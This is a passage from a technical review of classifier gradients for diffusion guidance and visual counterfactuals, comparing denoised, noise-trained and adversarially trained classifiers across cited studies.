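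These bounds apply only to bounded functions. A probability never exceeds 1, so C = 1, but a log-probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. A sharper lemma covers this case, and Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) use it in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* to derive the certified radius of randomized smoothing. If p̂ is the classifier's probability averaged over noise, then Φ⁻¹(p̂) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. So where p̂ is 0.01, the gradient of log p̂ has a length of at most 2.7/σ.

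The same guarantee holds for the diffusion-denoised classifier when one averages its probabilities over noise draws, because its probability is also a bounded function of the noisy image. It also holds for an off-the-shelf classifier with no denoiser, even if that classifier labels noisy images badly, so it does not show what the denoiser contributes. The guarantee does not cover the average of the chained gradients, which is the gradient of an average log-probability, unless the log-probabilities are bounded.

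A single noise draw has no such guarantee. With the draw held fixed, the pipeline's probability is a shifted copy of the unaveraged function, so its slopes are just as steep. In the earlier one-pixel example with σ = 0.5, the denoiser's derivative at a noisy value of 0 is 4. A classifier with log-odds 4u has a probability slope of 1 there, so the pipeline's slope is 4. Averaging the probability over noise reduces the slope at an input of 0 to about 0.75, below the limit of 1.6. An average over a small, fixed set of draws falls between these two cases and may still be steep in places.

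Shen and colleagues apply their proposition to noise-trained classifiers, but training a classifier on noisy images is different from averaging its outputs over noise. A noise-trained network gives one output for each noisy image, and its training doesn't enforce the proposition's bound on the gradient. Even a perfect noise-trained classifier can exceed that bound. In the one-pixel example at σ = 0.5, the true probability of +1 has a slope of 2 at a noisy value of 0, above the bound of 1.6. The proposition is a good reason to expect smoother gradients from averaged classifiers, but it is only suggestive for noise-trained ones.

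With a smoother classifier gradient, image generation takes fewer sampling steps to reach the same accuracy. Shen and colleagues show that the error from taking steps of finite size grows with the Lipschitz constant of the combined denoising and guidance term. But a smooth gradient doesn't necessarily contain recognizable image features. For example, a classifier that gives every image the same probability has a gradient of zero everywhere, which is perfectly smooth.

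### Pictures painted by gradient steps

Kaur and colleagues showed that smoothed classifiers have perceptually aligned gradients without any adversarial training. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet images with noise at σ = 0.5. Starting from a photograph, they took 300 gradient steps to raise the target class's average logit (the classifier's score before conversion to a probability). They estimated each gradient from 20 noise draws. They let the image move a Euclidean distance of up to 40, which is about a tenth of the pixel range per value if the change is spread evenly.

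The steps added visible features of the target class to the photograph when taken with the smoothed classifier, but appeared only to add noise with an ordinary ResNet-50. Kaur and colleagues also generated images from starting points drawn from a Gaussian fitted to each class. These images resembled the class but often lacked overall coherence. One image of a solar dish, for instance, showed several overlapping dishes.

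At a noise level of σ = 0.25, the steps tended to scatter features of the class across the image, while at σ = 1.0 they tended to produce a single object. This fits the Gaussian example, in which more noise removes fainter patterns from the gradient, because a large, coherent object is among the few things that remain visible through heavy noise.

Averaging over more draws had a surprisingly small effect. Pictures made with one draw per step looked "a bit less developed" than the others, and there was little difference between 20 draws and 75. Noise training may therefore matter more than averaging, but the experiment does not separate the two if each step uses fresh noise, because 300 steps with one draw each still combine 300 draws. It also does not show a single gradient from one draw, which is what Sastry and colleagues displayed for their diffusion-denoised classifiers.

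Shen and colleagues made a similar comparison of four ImageNet classifiers, with "cock" and "goldfinch" as the target classes. They started from a random background and accumulated 1,000 gradient steps without a diffusion model. The noise-trained classifier also takes a timestep as input, which they lowered by one at each step, as if the image were becoming less noisy. The pictures from this classifier resembled the two birds. Those from an off-the-shelf ResNet-50 were unrecognisable, and those from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were the most vivid.

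This is good evidence that noise training helps an ordinary classifier, but it does not test the chained gradient, because the off-the-shelf ResNet-50 received the image directly and its gradient never passed through a denoiser Jacobian. The changing timestep may also have helped the noise-trained classifier by letting it form coarse shapes before details.

The fourth classifier was the same off-the-shelf ResNet-50 with random augmentation. At each step, Shen and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random alterations of the image, such as shifts, changes of size or colour, and missing patches. They chose these alterations because averaging over Gaussian noise in so many dimensions would need an impractical number of copies. The colour and shape of the birds began to appear, so an off-the-shelf classifier can give partly recognisable pictures without noise training or a diffusion model.

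Random augmentation can also be combined with the chained gradient by altering the denoised image before classification. Shen and colleagues did this when steering an ImageNet diffusion model with text. Their method scored 27.7 for agreement between image and text, while the best earlier method scored 25.9. They also changed the size of the guidance steps, so augmentation may account for only part of the gain.

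### Guidance as a test

Classifier guidance gives a more practical measure of gradient quality than looking at pictures of gradients. Guidance shifts the mean μ of each of a diffusion model's sampling steps in the direction of a classifier's gradient:

μ′ = μ + s Σ ∇ log p(y | x̃)

Here Σ is the variance of the step, and the number s sets the strength of the guidance. A useful gradient should lead to realistic images of class y. Dhariwal and Nichol used an ImageNet classifier trained on noisy images for this in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021). They had to set s above 1 for their unconditional models, and the classifier's probability for the requested class then rose to nearly 100%.

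In *GradCheck*, Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) compared a noise-trained classifier with one trained on clean images, using the same guidance procedure for both. Each image in their simple dataset showed one of four kinds of sports ball on a white background. Both classifiers used the same small network architecture and labelled about 99% of clean images correctly. On noisy images from the whole diffusion schedule, the noise-trained classifier labelled 64.1% correctly, while the clean-trained classifier labelled 26.7% correctly, barely above chance.

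They guided the diffusion model with either the gradient at the noisy image or the chained gradient, and tried each with and without Adam, a standard optimisation method that replaces the current gradient with a running average and rescales each pixel's value by its typical size. The table shows the share of generated images that the guiding classifier assigned to the target class, and the FID (lower is better) between generated images and real images of that class.

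| Gradient | Clean-trained: target class | Clean-trained: FID | Noise-trained: target class | Noise-trained: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the noisy image | 15.6% | 126.5 | 96.9% | 26.6 |
| Chained | 39.1% | 103.3 | 81.3% | 38.1 |
| At the noisy image, with Adam | 15.6% | 127.5 | 92.2% | 26.6 |
| Chained, with Adam | 85.9% | 24.3 | 78.1% | 34.5 |

Passing the gradient through the denoiser helped the clean-trained classifier, but it still performed far worse than the noise-trained one. Adding Adam closed most of the gap. Adam alone did not help the clean-trained classifier, although it made successive gradients more similar, so consistent gradients are of little use if they contain no information about the class.

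The denoiser made the noise-trained classifier worse. Vaeth and colleagues suspect that it over-regularised gradients that were already good. The classifier may also have done worse because blurred denoised images look different from the noisy images it was trained on.

Each setting produced only 64 images, too few for a reliable FID, so the slightly lower FID of the chained gradient with Adam is weak evidence that it beats the gradient of a classifier trained on noisy images. The large differences in accuracy are more convincing, but accuracy was measured with the same classifier that guided the images, and that classifier can give an image the intended label even if it doesn't show the right ball.

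### How quickly the gradient changes

In a larger study, *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, the same group (Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) measured the gradients before using them for guidance. They trained two classifiers to recognise the "female" label in CelebA face photographs, one on clean images and one on images with noise from a 400-step diffusion schedule. The clean-trained classifier's accuracy on noisy images fell to chance within the first quarter of the schedule, but one-shot denoising restored high accuracy over much of the schedule.

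For each photograph, they made two noisy copies, x_t and x_{t−1}, at neighbouring steps of the schedule. Both copies contained the same noise pattern at slightly different strengths, so they were nearly identical. The gradient sensitivity is

S_g = ‖g(x_t) − g(x_{t−1})‖ / ‖x_t − x_{t−1}‖

where g is the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the noisy image. A high value means that a tiny change in the noise greatly changes the gradient.

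The clean-trained classifier was the most sensitive. Its chained gradient was substantially less sensitive, and the noise-trained classifier was the least sensitive. The denoiser therefore provided some, but not all, of the smoothness that comes with noise training.

S_g depends on both the direction and the size of the gradients. Multiplying every gradient by 0.1 cuts S_g tenfold without changing any gradient's direction. Denoisers shrink most components of a gradient, so shrinkage could account for part of the chained gradient's improvement. Cosine similarity, which Vaeth and colleagues had used in *GradCheck*, would have avoided this problem.

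To steady the chained gradient further, they replaced it with a moving average over time steps. Each new average is 0.99 times the old one plus 0.01 times the current gradient. This reduced the sensitivity to about that of the noise-trained classifier, especially in the less noisy half of the schedule. The drop is partly automatic, since consecutive averages differ by only 1% of the gap between the new gradient and the old average. Adam, by contrast, increased the sensitivity at high noise because its rescaling magnified the differences between steps.

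Shen and colleagues' proposition does not apply to this moving average. The proposition concerns an average over noise draws, but sampling changes the image and the noise level at each step as well as adding fresh noise. The moving average starts at zero, and with a constant gradient it would reach only 63% of that gradient's value after 100 steps. Vaeth and colleagues wanted this delay because the earliest steps, where the image is almost pure noise, give the least reliable gradients.

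The sampling results are more informative than the sensitivity scores. For CelebA and the sports balls, Vaeth and colleagues generated 50,176 images per setting. Guidance with the clean-trained classifier's gradient at the noisy image failed completely on CelebA, pushing the images so far off course that the diffusion model could not correct them. The chained gradient produced the requested class when the guidance was strong enough, even without a moving average. Its poor result in *GradCheck*, where all methods used the same strength, may therefore have been partly due to scale.

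With the moving average, the chained gradient reached a class-specific FID of 13.9 on CelebA, better than the noise-trained classifier at any strength they tried. For the sports balls, this time with three kinds and baseballs as the target, the guided images compared with unguided ones as follows:

| Sports balls | Labelled baseball | FID against baseballs | FID against all balls |
|---|---|---|---|
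| No guidance | 29.6% | 155.2 | 54.4 |
| Chained gradient with moving average | 91.1% | 18.5 | 69.6 |

The last column gets worse because a set of baseballs is less varied than the full dataset. The fall in class-specific FID is better evidence than the 91.1%, which again comes from the classifier that provided the guidance. The method also worked with an existing diffusion model for 256-by-256-pixel faces. More than 99% of 1,024 images received the target label, and the class-specific FID fell by 7.5. In some cases, guidance only slightly changed a male face towards what the classifier classified as female.

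A chained gradient can thus be less stable at each step than the gradient of a noise-trained classifier, yet guide generation at least as well when averaged over steps. These experiments all used simple classes and one small classifier architecture. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) describes guidance from clean-image classifiers as often weak or misaligned, especially at high noise.

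### Noise training can also fall short

On ImageNet, the gradients of an off-the-shelf classifier given denoised images can be more useful for guidance than those of a classifier trained on noisy images. In *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) generated 10,000 images with each of several guidance classifiers. The noise-trained classifier gave an FID of 8.27. An off-the-shelf ResNet gave 8.61 when it received noisy images and 7.17 when it received denoised ones.

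Ma and colleagues attribute this to calibration, the agreement between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. The noise-trained classifier was better calibrated at low noise and the off-the-shelf classifier at high noise. Using the off-the-shelf classifier for the first 200 of 250 sampling steps and the noise-trained one for the last 50 lowered the FID to 6.94.

They also smoothed the off-the-shelf classifier without adding noise or retraining it. Ordinary ResNets use ReLU, a function with a sharp corner at zero, which they replaced with a rounded version. This alone reduced the FID from 7.17 to 6.61, so some of the benefit of smoothness is available without noise training.

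Ma and colleagues' comparison shows that training on noisy images can leave a classifier with poor probabilities at high noise, where little of the image is left to learn from. It does not show that the chained gradient works better than noise training, because they define the guidance as the classifier's gradient at the denoised image, without the denoiser Jacobian.

When an off-the-shelf classifier becomes very confident in the target class, guidance stops, because the gradient of the log-probability approaches zero as the probability approaches 1. Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization*, used a similar method on ImageNet and found that the classifier had near-perfect confidence on the most confident quarter of the images throughout most of sampling. Finetuning the classifier for better calibration improved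 the FID by about 3%. They also added a term to the guidance that keeps it active when the classifier is already confident. A small chained gradient may therefore reflect an overconfident classifier, even if the image does not yet show the class clearly.

### A classifier that receives both images

Sastry and colleagues combined the two approaches in what they call a denoising-augmented classifier. Its inputs are the noisy image, a one-shot denoised version of it, and the noise level. They kept the noisy image so that the network could use information from both images.

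The denoised image is computed from the noisy one, so it contains no extra information about the original. It can still make the classifier's task easier, because the diffusion model has already learned to separate image from noise. A classifier trained on noisy images has to learn this from class labels alone, and Sastry and colleagues note that such classifiers often underfit.

Adding the denoised image as an input raised accuracy on noisy test images, with noise levels drawn from the whole schedule, from 54.8% to 57.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 33.8% to 36.1% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 comparison is cleaner because Sastry and colleagues trained both classifiers themselves. For ImageNet, they added a layer for the denoised image to Dhariwal and Nichol's noise-trained classifier, finetuned the network for 50,000 steps and compared it with the original, so some of the gain could come from the additional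 training.

To find out which input mattered more, they replaced each one in turn with zeros. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 57.2% to 50.1% without the noisy image, and predictions became random without the denoised one. The network evidently relied mainly on the denoised image and used the noisy one as a supplement. The noisy image is still useful on its own, since the ordinary noise-trained classifier reached 54.8% with nothing else. Replacing an input with zeros may exaggerate both drops, because the network saw nothing like that in training.

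The gradient of this classifier has two parts. If ℓ(x̃, u) is its log-probability for a class, given a noisy image x̃ and a denoised image u, then

g = ∂ℓ/∂x̃ + Jᵀ ∂ℓ/∂u, evaluated at u = D(x̃)

The first part of the gradient reaches the pixels directly, as in a noise-trained classifier, and the second is a chained gradient. Sastry and colleagues compared the total gradient with that of the noise-trained classifier for the same noisy images. Again judging by eye, they found the total gradient more structured and closer to the content of the clean image.

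This is the closest visual comparison between the two approaches, but the denoising-augmented classifier was also trained on noisy images. It shows that adding a denoised input can make a noise-trained classifier's gradient look better. None of these studies shows an off-the-shelf classifier's chained gradient beside a noise-trained classifier's gradient for the same noisy image.

Sastry and colleagues then used the classifiers for guidance and generated 50,000 images with each. On CIFAR-10, the denoised input lowered the FID from 2.81 to 2.34 and raised the inception score from 9.59 to 9.88. The inception score is higher when a standard classifier is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. Coverage within each class, a measure of how much of the variety of real images the generated ones reproduce, rose from 0.71 to 0.77.

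The ImageNet comparison includes two other noise-trained classifiers. One was trained with an extra term that discourages overconfident predictions, and the other with both that term and adversarial training. In the table, precision measures how many generated images resemble real ones, and recall measures how much of the variety in real images the generated ones cover.

| Guidance classifier | FID | Inception score | Precision | Recall |
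|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained | 5.46 | 194.5 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Noise-trained, less confident | 5.34 | 196.8 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Noise-trained and adversarially trained | 5.44 | 142.6 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Denoising-augmented | 5.24 | 201.7 | 0.81 | 0.49 |

The denoising-augmented classifier has the best inception score and, by a small margin, the best FID. (The DiffAug paper gives the noise-trained classifier's FID as 5.44 in its main results and 5.46 in its appendix.) The noise-trained classifier does slightly better on a variant of FID that is more sensitive to spatial layout, at 5.32 compared with 5.37. The diffusion model in this experiment received the class label, so it could produce the right class without a classifier. The scores therefore measure how well each gradient refines an image, and are weak evidence of whether it could have supplied the class by itself.

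One more comparison suggests that the benefit does not depend on a denoised input. Another group had trained CIFAR-10 guidance classifiers on noisy images with an additional loss that penalises errors in the gradient. Sastry and colleagues trained a denoising-augmented classifier with the same kind of network and obtained a comparable FID and inception score, although some of their class-specific scores were higher. Training a classifier's gradient directly may achieve much of what the denoiser provides, without backpropagating through a diffusion model at every step.

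## How do they compare with the gradients of adversarially trained classifiers?

Adversarial training gives a classifier recognisable gradients without a diffusion model or any other generative model. For each training image x with label y, the trainer looks for the small change δ that most increases the classification loss L, then adjusts the classifier to lower the loss on the changed image:

minimise the average of max L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

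The usual search method, projected gradient descent, takes several steps along the gradient of the loss and moves the image back to within ε of the original whenever a step takes it beyond that distance.

In the previous section's example of two classes, the best classifier of clean images has a slope 500 times as steep along the faint pattern as along the snout. But the class averages are only 0.1 apart along the faint pattern, so an attacker with ε = 0.5 can move an image along it by five times that distance. A classifier that used only this pattern would get every attacked image wrong. The best linear classifier against this attacker has a slope along the faint pattern a tenth as steep as along the snout. That ratio was a quarter for the best classifier of images with noise at σ = 0.5, and also for the best clean-image classifier behind a denoiser. The linear classifier that is best against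 the attacker labels 84% of clean images and 69% of attacked images correctly.

Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, give a more general argument that ordinary training leaves gradients unconstrained. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit changes the logits' gradients but not the probabilities, and so not the loss. They argue that adversarial training removes this freedom because its attacks depend on the gradients. However, the attacks follow the gradient of the loss, which g does not affect, so adversarial training leaves the logits' gradients just as free. Adding g also does not change the gradient of the log-probability. A better explanation is that ordinary training tests the classifier only at the training images, while adversarial training also tests it at the worst points nearby.

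### Insensitivity off the manifold

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain the likeness by relating it to the data manifold. Let f be the classifier's output for one class, P the projection onto the tangent directions at an image x, and u a small Gaussian perturbation. The part of u that leads off the manifold is u_off = u − Pu. They define two properties:

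- The classifier is off-manifold robust, with constant ρ₁, if E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≤ ρ₁.
- Its gradient is aligned with the manifold, with constant ρ₂, if ‖∇f(x) − P∇f(x)‖² / ‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ ρ₂.

The first ratio measures how much of the classifier's sensitivity to random perturbations comes from directions off the manifold. The second is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in those directions. Their Theorem 1 states that the two properties are equivalent, with ρ₁ = ρ₂, as the perturbation shrinks to zero. The proof is short:

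1. For a small perturbation, f(x + u) − f(x) is approximately ∇f(x) · u.
2. If each component of u has variance τ², the average of (∇f(x) · u)² is τ²‖∇f(x)‖².
3. Replacing u with u_off leaves only the off-manifold part of the gradient, so the average becomes τ²‖∇f(x) − P∇f(x)‖².
4. Dividing the second average by the first cancels τ² and gives the alignment ratio.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, where clean images form a thin strip, the classifier's gradient was (1, 10), so 99% of its squared length came from the component pointing off the strip. Adding the denoiser at σ = 0.5 changed the gradient to about (0.94, 0.38) and reduced that share to 14%.

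The theorem holds for any differentiable function, so it does not explain why adversarial training should produce an aligned gradient when the attacker may move an image in any direction, on or off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues offer two arguments. First, a classifier must respond to some changes along the manifold to tell classes apart, so reducing its sensitivity there eventually raises the classification loss, whereas reducing it off the manifold does not, because no training images lie there. Second, the weights of a linear model are its gradient, so if the data lie in a flat subspace, a penalty on the size of the weights removes any component of the gradient outside that subspace. The paper acknowledges that neither argument is a proof for deep networks.

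### Three regimes of robustness

To test the explanation, Srinivas and colleagues trained increasingly robust ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10. They used adversarial training, noisy training images, and penalties on the gradient's size and on changes in the output under noise. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder that compresses each image to 128 numbers, which gives 128 tangent directions out of 3,072. A gradient of random noise would have 96% of its squared length off this estimated manifold.

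The results fell into three regimes:

- **Weak robustness.** The classifiers were accurate, but more sensitive to changes off the manifold than along it.
- **Bayes-aligned robustness.** Sensitivity off the manifold had fallen below sensitivity along it, which had hardly changed. The classifiers were still accurate, and their gradients looked most like the object.
- **Excessive robustness.** Sensitivity along the manifold also fell, accuracy dropped steeply, and the gradients lost their likeness.

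They used LPIPS to measure how similar each input gradient was to the score from a separate diffusion model, at σ = 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 1.2 for a 64-pixel version of ImageNet. LPIPS compares two pictures by the responses they produce inside AlexNet, an early image classifier. On both datasets, similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then fell. On full-size ImageNet, where they used existing adversarially trained networks, similarity rose with robustness, but they tested no excessively robust networks.

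This is much better evidence than a few selected pictures, but the measure has weaknesses. An ideal classifier's gradient is a difference of scores, but it is unavailable, so Srinivas and colleagues compare gradients with a single score instead. At a natural image, the score is the denoised image minus the original, divided by σ², so it probably consists largely of edges and fine detail that the denoiser alters. A gradient that only traced the image's edges might therefore match the score well, so an edge detector would be a useful control.

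They also differentiated logits rather than log-probabilities. For the main CIFAR-10 results, they summed the logit gradients of all ten classes. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit could turn this sum into anything without changing any predictions. The adversarial loss therefore cannot explain why the sum resembles the score, and the cause must lie in the network's architecture and the way it trains. The gradient of a single class's logit gave similar results, but adding g(x) could change it just as freely.

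### What the denoiser supplies

The denoiser makes a diffusion-denoised classifier insensitive to changes that move the image off the manifold. When the noise is small, the denoiser acts roughly as a projection onto the manifold, so moving the noisy image off the manifold hardly changes the denoised image that the classifier receives. By the theorem, the chained gradient then lies mostly along the manifold. With adversarial training, this insensitivity has to be trained into each classifier, while a denoiser provides some of it for any classifier, even one with random weights.

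However, the denoiser only divides the classifier's off-manifold slope by some factor, which is 26 in the strip example at σ = 0.5. If the classifier's gradient were (1, 1000) instead of (1, 10), the chained gradient would be about (0.94, 38), which still points almost straight off the strip. A plain classifier that is extremely sensitive to invisible changes can therefore keep a largely off-manifold gradient even behind a good denoiser, whereas adversarial training reduces the classifier's own off-manifold slope.

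As the noise level rises, the strip example goes through roughly the same three regimes. With the original gradient of (1, 10), the off-manifold share is 96% at σ = 0.1 and 14% at σ = 0.5. At σ = 10 it is below 0.1%, but the denoiser has also removed 96% of the slope along the strip, which the classifier needs to tell images apart.

### Directions that carry the label

A gradient can lie along the data manifold without showing the class. For example, changing the sky behind a dog gives another natural image, so the change lies along the manifold, but it may be unrelated to the label. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a signal, the pixels that carry information about the label, and a distractor, the pixels that are statistically independent of it. They propose that gradients are perceptually aligned exactly when they lie on the signal manifold, which covers only variation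 in the signal.

An ideal classifier has this property, as they prove from the formula

∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ log p(x | y) − Σ_j p(j | x) ∇ log p(x | j)

The distractor contributes the same amount to the score of every class. Since the probabilities p(j | x) add up to 1, its contribution to the sum equals its contribution to the first term, and the two cancel.

The denoiser has no such cancellation. Suppose a classifier's gradient is 1 along a change to the dog, 1 along a change to the background and 10 along a pattern of static, which lies off the data manifold. If the denoiser multiplies these by 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the chained gradient is (0.9, 0.9, 0.1). The static's share of the squared length falls from 98% to 0.6%, but the background now accounts for about half. An unconditional diffusion model is trained without labels, so it has no information about which natural variation matters for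 the class.

Training can teach a classifier to ignore the background. Srinivas and colleagues tested this with images that contained a handwritten digit and, above or below it, the letter A, which carried no information about the digit. An ordinary classifier was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and an adversarially trained one was even less sensitive to noise on the letter, by a wide margin. Repeating the test with a chained gradient would need a different distractor, such as a randomly chosen letter. Because the letter was always an A, a denoiser could reconstruct it exactly once its position was clear, and would suppress its gradient for reasons unrelated to the label.

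Natural photographs rarely divide neatly into signal and distractor. If dogs usually appear on grass, the grass counts as signal because it carries information about the label. Adversarial training should not remove it, since a small attack cannot make grass look like a different background. Srinivas and colleagues note that with many diverse classes, there may be no distractor at all. An adversarially trained classifier's gradient may therefore show the background, as the chained gradient does, but for a different reason.

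### A fair measure of likeness

For ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers, the similarity measure of Srinivas and colleagues is at least independent, because the diffusion model is not used to compute the gradient. Using the measure on a chained gradient would be circular if the same diffusion model supplied both the denoiser and the score. The denoiser's Jacobian is I + σ²H, where H is the derivative of the score, so the chained gradient and the score would both contain outlines and textures that the diffusion model has learned. Even random noise passed through the Jacobian might look similar to the score.

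Using a second diffusion model would only partly solve this, since two good models of the same images should have similar Jacobians. The score is also the wrong thing to compare the chained gradient with. At a noisy image, the score points mostly back towards the manifold, while the chained gradient runs mostly along it. A good chained gradient could therefore have almost no directional similarity to the score, and a meaningless one could still look very similar to it.

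A fairer measurement would test whether the gradient identifies its class:

1. Take a set of noisy images and compute the chained gradient of each for several classes.
2. For each class, compute the class-conditional score minus the unconditional score, using a diffusion model trained separately from the denoiser. This estimates the ideal gradient.
3. Compare each chained gradient with the estimates for all the classes, keeping the signs, and record how often the closest match is the right class.
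4. Repeat the test with a randomised classifier, whose matches should be right no more often than chance.

The denoiser's Jacobian is the same for every class, so it adds no information to the test about which class is right. It can affect how clearly the gradient reflects the classifier's own information about the class, and one would want to measure that effect. One could run the same test on an adversarially trained classifier, but a fair comparison would require training that classifier on noisy images.

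### An adversarially trained classifier for guidance

Kawar and colleagues adversarially trained a classifier to guide a diffusion model. They added noise to each ImageNet training image, then attacked the noisy image with up to seven gradient steps, within a distance of 0.5. They stopped each attack as soon as the classifier misclassified the image, because full attacks on very noisy images could overwhelm the classifier early in training. It had the same architecture as Dhariwal and Nichol's noise-trained classifier.

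At several noise levels, the new classifier's gradients showed the object more clearly and contained less static than those of the noise-trained one, so adversarial training seems to add something beyond noise training. The evidence is again a handful of pictures, but Kawar and colleagues also measured the effect on generated images. The diffusion model received the class label in every case.

| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
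|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Noise-trained classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Noise-trained and adversarially trained classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

They also showed people 200 pairs of images, one guided by each classifier. In 61.5% of pairs, most of those who chose a side preferred the adversarially trained classifier's image, and in 31.5% most preferred the other. Individual answers were more evenly split, with 40.4% for the adversarially trained classifier's image, 32.4% for the other, and the rest for no difference. These gains are modest. In Sastry and colleagues' guidance comparison, a classifier with both kinds of training hardly improved the FID and had lower precision.

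### Correcting a plain classifier's gradient

The most direct comparison comes from counterfactual images. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) started from a half-noised photograph and used the chained gradient to guide an unconditional diffusion model towards a new class. When the classifier was a Swin transformer, which is strong on ImageNet but not adversarially trained, the edits were barely visible and resembled adversarial examples, so the denoiser had not made the gradient useful enough.

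They corrected it with an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Both classifiers received the same denoised image, and both gradients passed back through the denoiser. If the adversarially trained classifier's gradient was within 30 degrees of the plain one's, they used it unchanged. Otherwise they rotated the plain gradient 30 degrees towards it. For two perpendicular gradients of length 1, this gives 0.87 times the plain gradient plus 0.5 times the adversarially trained one. A small enough step in this direction still raises the plain classifier's log-probability. When the limit was 15 degrees or less, the edits often had no features of the new class, but at 30 degrees or more all the examples had them.

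In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of this correction. They edited 300 ImageNet photographs from six classes, changing each towards a similar class, such as from cheetah to leopard. They then checked whether the guiding classifier gave the new label and whether other classifiers agreed. Every row in the table uses the chained gradient, and the last column gives the range across the other trained classifiers.

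| Guiding classifier | Correction | New label from guiding classifier | New label from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | not needed | 84% | 66–76% |
| Noise-trained | no | 95% | 5–30% |
| ConvNeXt, plain | no | 83% | 1–20% |
| ConvNeXt, plain | yes | 95% | 28–54% |
| Swin, plain | no | 71% | 1–28% |
| Swin, plain | yes | 90% | 30–64% |
| AlexNet with random weights | no | 0% | 0–4% |
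| AlexNet with random weights | yes | 0% | 14–23% |

With the same denoiser and procedure, the adversarially trained classifier produced edits that other classifiers usually recognised, but the uncorrected plain classifiers did not. Adversarial training evidently adds something that the denoiser lacks. The noise-trained classifier did somewhat better than the plain ones but was much closer to them than to the adversarially trained one. These results are averages over only six pairs of classes, and the pairs differed greatly, but the gap between the adversarially trained classifier and the others is too wide for that to explain.

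The correction could be needed for two reasons. The plain classifier's gradients may be so large off the manifold that they remain large after the denoiser has reduced them. Or the classifier may respond to small, natural changes that don't alter what the picture shows, and no denoiser should remove those. In the second case, the barely visible edit is an accurate explanation. Väth and colleagues lean towards the second reason, since they conclude that most of the classifiers they tested rely on features that are not truly important for the class.

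Despite this failure, a plain classifier's chained gradient can contain useful class information. As earlier sections described, such gradients visibly changed faces and sports balls when researchers averaged them over steps or repeated the attack many times. ImageNet's classes are harder, and Augustin and colleagues normalised each gradient and used one guidance strength for all images.

The random network, which serves as a control, had learned nothing. Yet with the correction, other classifiers assigned 14–23% of its edited images to the target class, compared with close to zero without it. The class features had come from the adversarially trained classifier, so an explanation made with the correction may partly describe that classifier rather than the one being explained. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Farid, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023) also reports that the adversarially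 trained classifier confounds these explanations.

Farid and colleagues replace the second classifier with a filter. They divide the chained gradient into patches and compare each with the class-conditional score minus the unconditional score. If the angle between the two is too large, they set that patch to zero. The remaining patches come entirely from the classifier being explained, but which ones remain depends on the diffusion model. If a classifier relied on something unrelated to the class, such as a watermark, the filter might hide that mistake, which an explanation should show.

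A denoiser can also improve an adversarially trained classifier's edits. Augustin and colleagues compared their diffusion method with one that uses the same adversarially trained classifier to change pixels directly. In a 20-person study, participants saw meaningful features of the new class in 62.0% of the diffusion edits and 48.4% of the direct ones. They found 34.7% of the diffusion edits realistic, compared with 24.6% of the direct ones. The diffusion edits also changed the images more, which may have made the new features easier to see.

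### Diffusion features in adversarial training

Some recent work uses a diffusion model's internal features instead of putting a denoiser in front of the classifier. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, trained small classifiers on the features of a frozen diffusion model. Without adversarial training, one of them correctly labelled 81% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 46% under AutoAttack. But the features depend on random noise, which can interfere with an attack. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, repeated the evaluation with an attack that accounts for the randomness, and accuracy under attack fell from 46.0% to 17.3%.

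The features still affect the gradient in a way that resembles adversarial training. Huang and colleagues attacked a linear classifier built on diffusion features, with the noise held fixed. The resulting changes to the images contained less fine detail than those from attacks on an ordinary classifier, and looked more like those from attacks on an adversarially trained one.

They then combined the two approaches. During adversarial training, they gave the classifier an attacked image and the frozen diffusion model a slightly noisy copy of the original. An extra loss term trained the classifier to produce features that a small network could map to the diffusion model's features. The diffusion model is needed only during training, so the final gradient is computed through the classifier alone.

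Most of the baselines already used training images generated by diffusion models, and adding the extra term improved their accuracy. On ImageNet, a ConvNeXt's accuracy rose from 74.4% to 76.3% on clean images and from 54.3% to 56.4% under attacks that change each pixel value by up to 4/255. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a Wide-ResNet trained with 20 million generated images rose from 67.3% to 67.9% under attacks of up to 8/255.

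The extra term also made the input gradients smaller, mostly in their coarse patterns, where the classifier was most sensitive. As a control, Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model's features with those of a network that had the same architecture as the diffusion model's encoder but was trained to classify noisy images. These features made the classifier more sensitive to medium and fine detail. In a smaller CIFAR-10 experiment, they reduced accuracy under attack from 63.4% to 62.6%, while the diffusion features raised it to 64.1%. Learning to denoise therefore seems to help in a way that learning to classify noisy images does not. Huang and colleagues measured the size and coarseness of the gradients but not whether they look more like the object.

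## When does a trained denoiser give a wrong or fragile gradient?

The identity J = Cov[x | x̃] / σ² holds only for a perfect denoiser. A trained denoiser's derivative can differ greatly from the ideal one, and the chained gradient then no longer reflects how the possible clean images vary.

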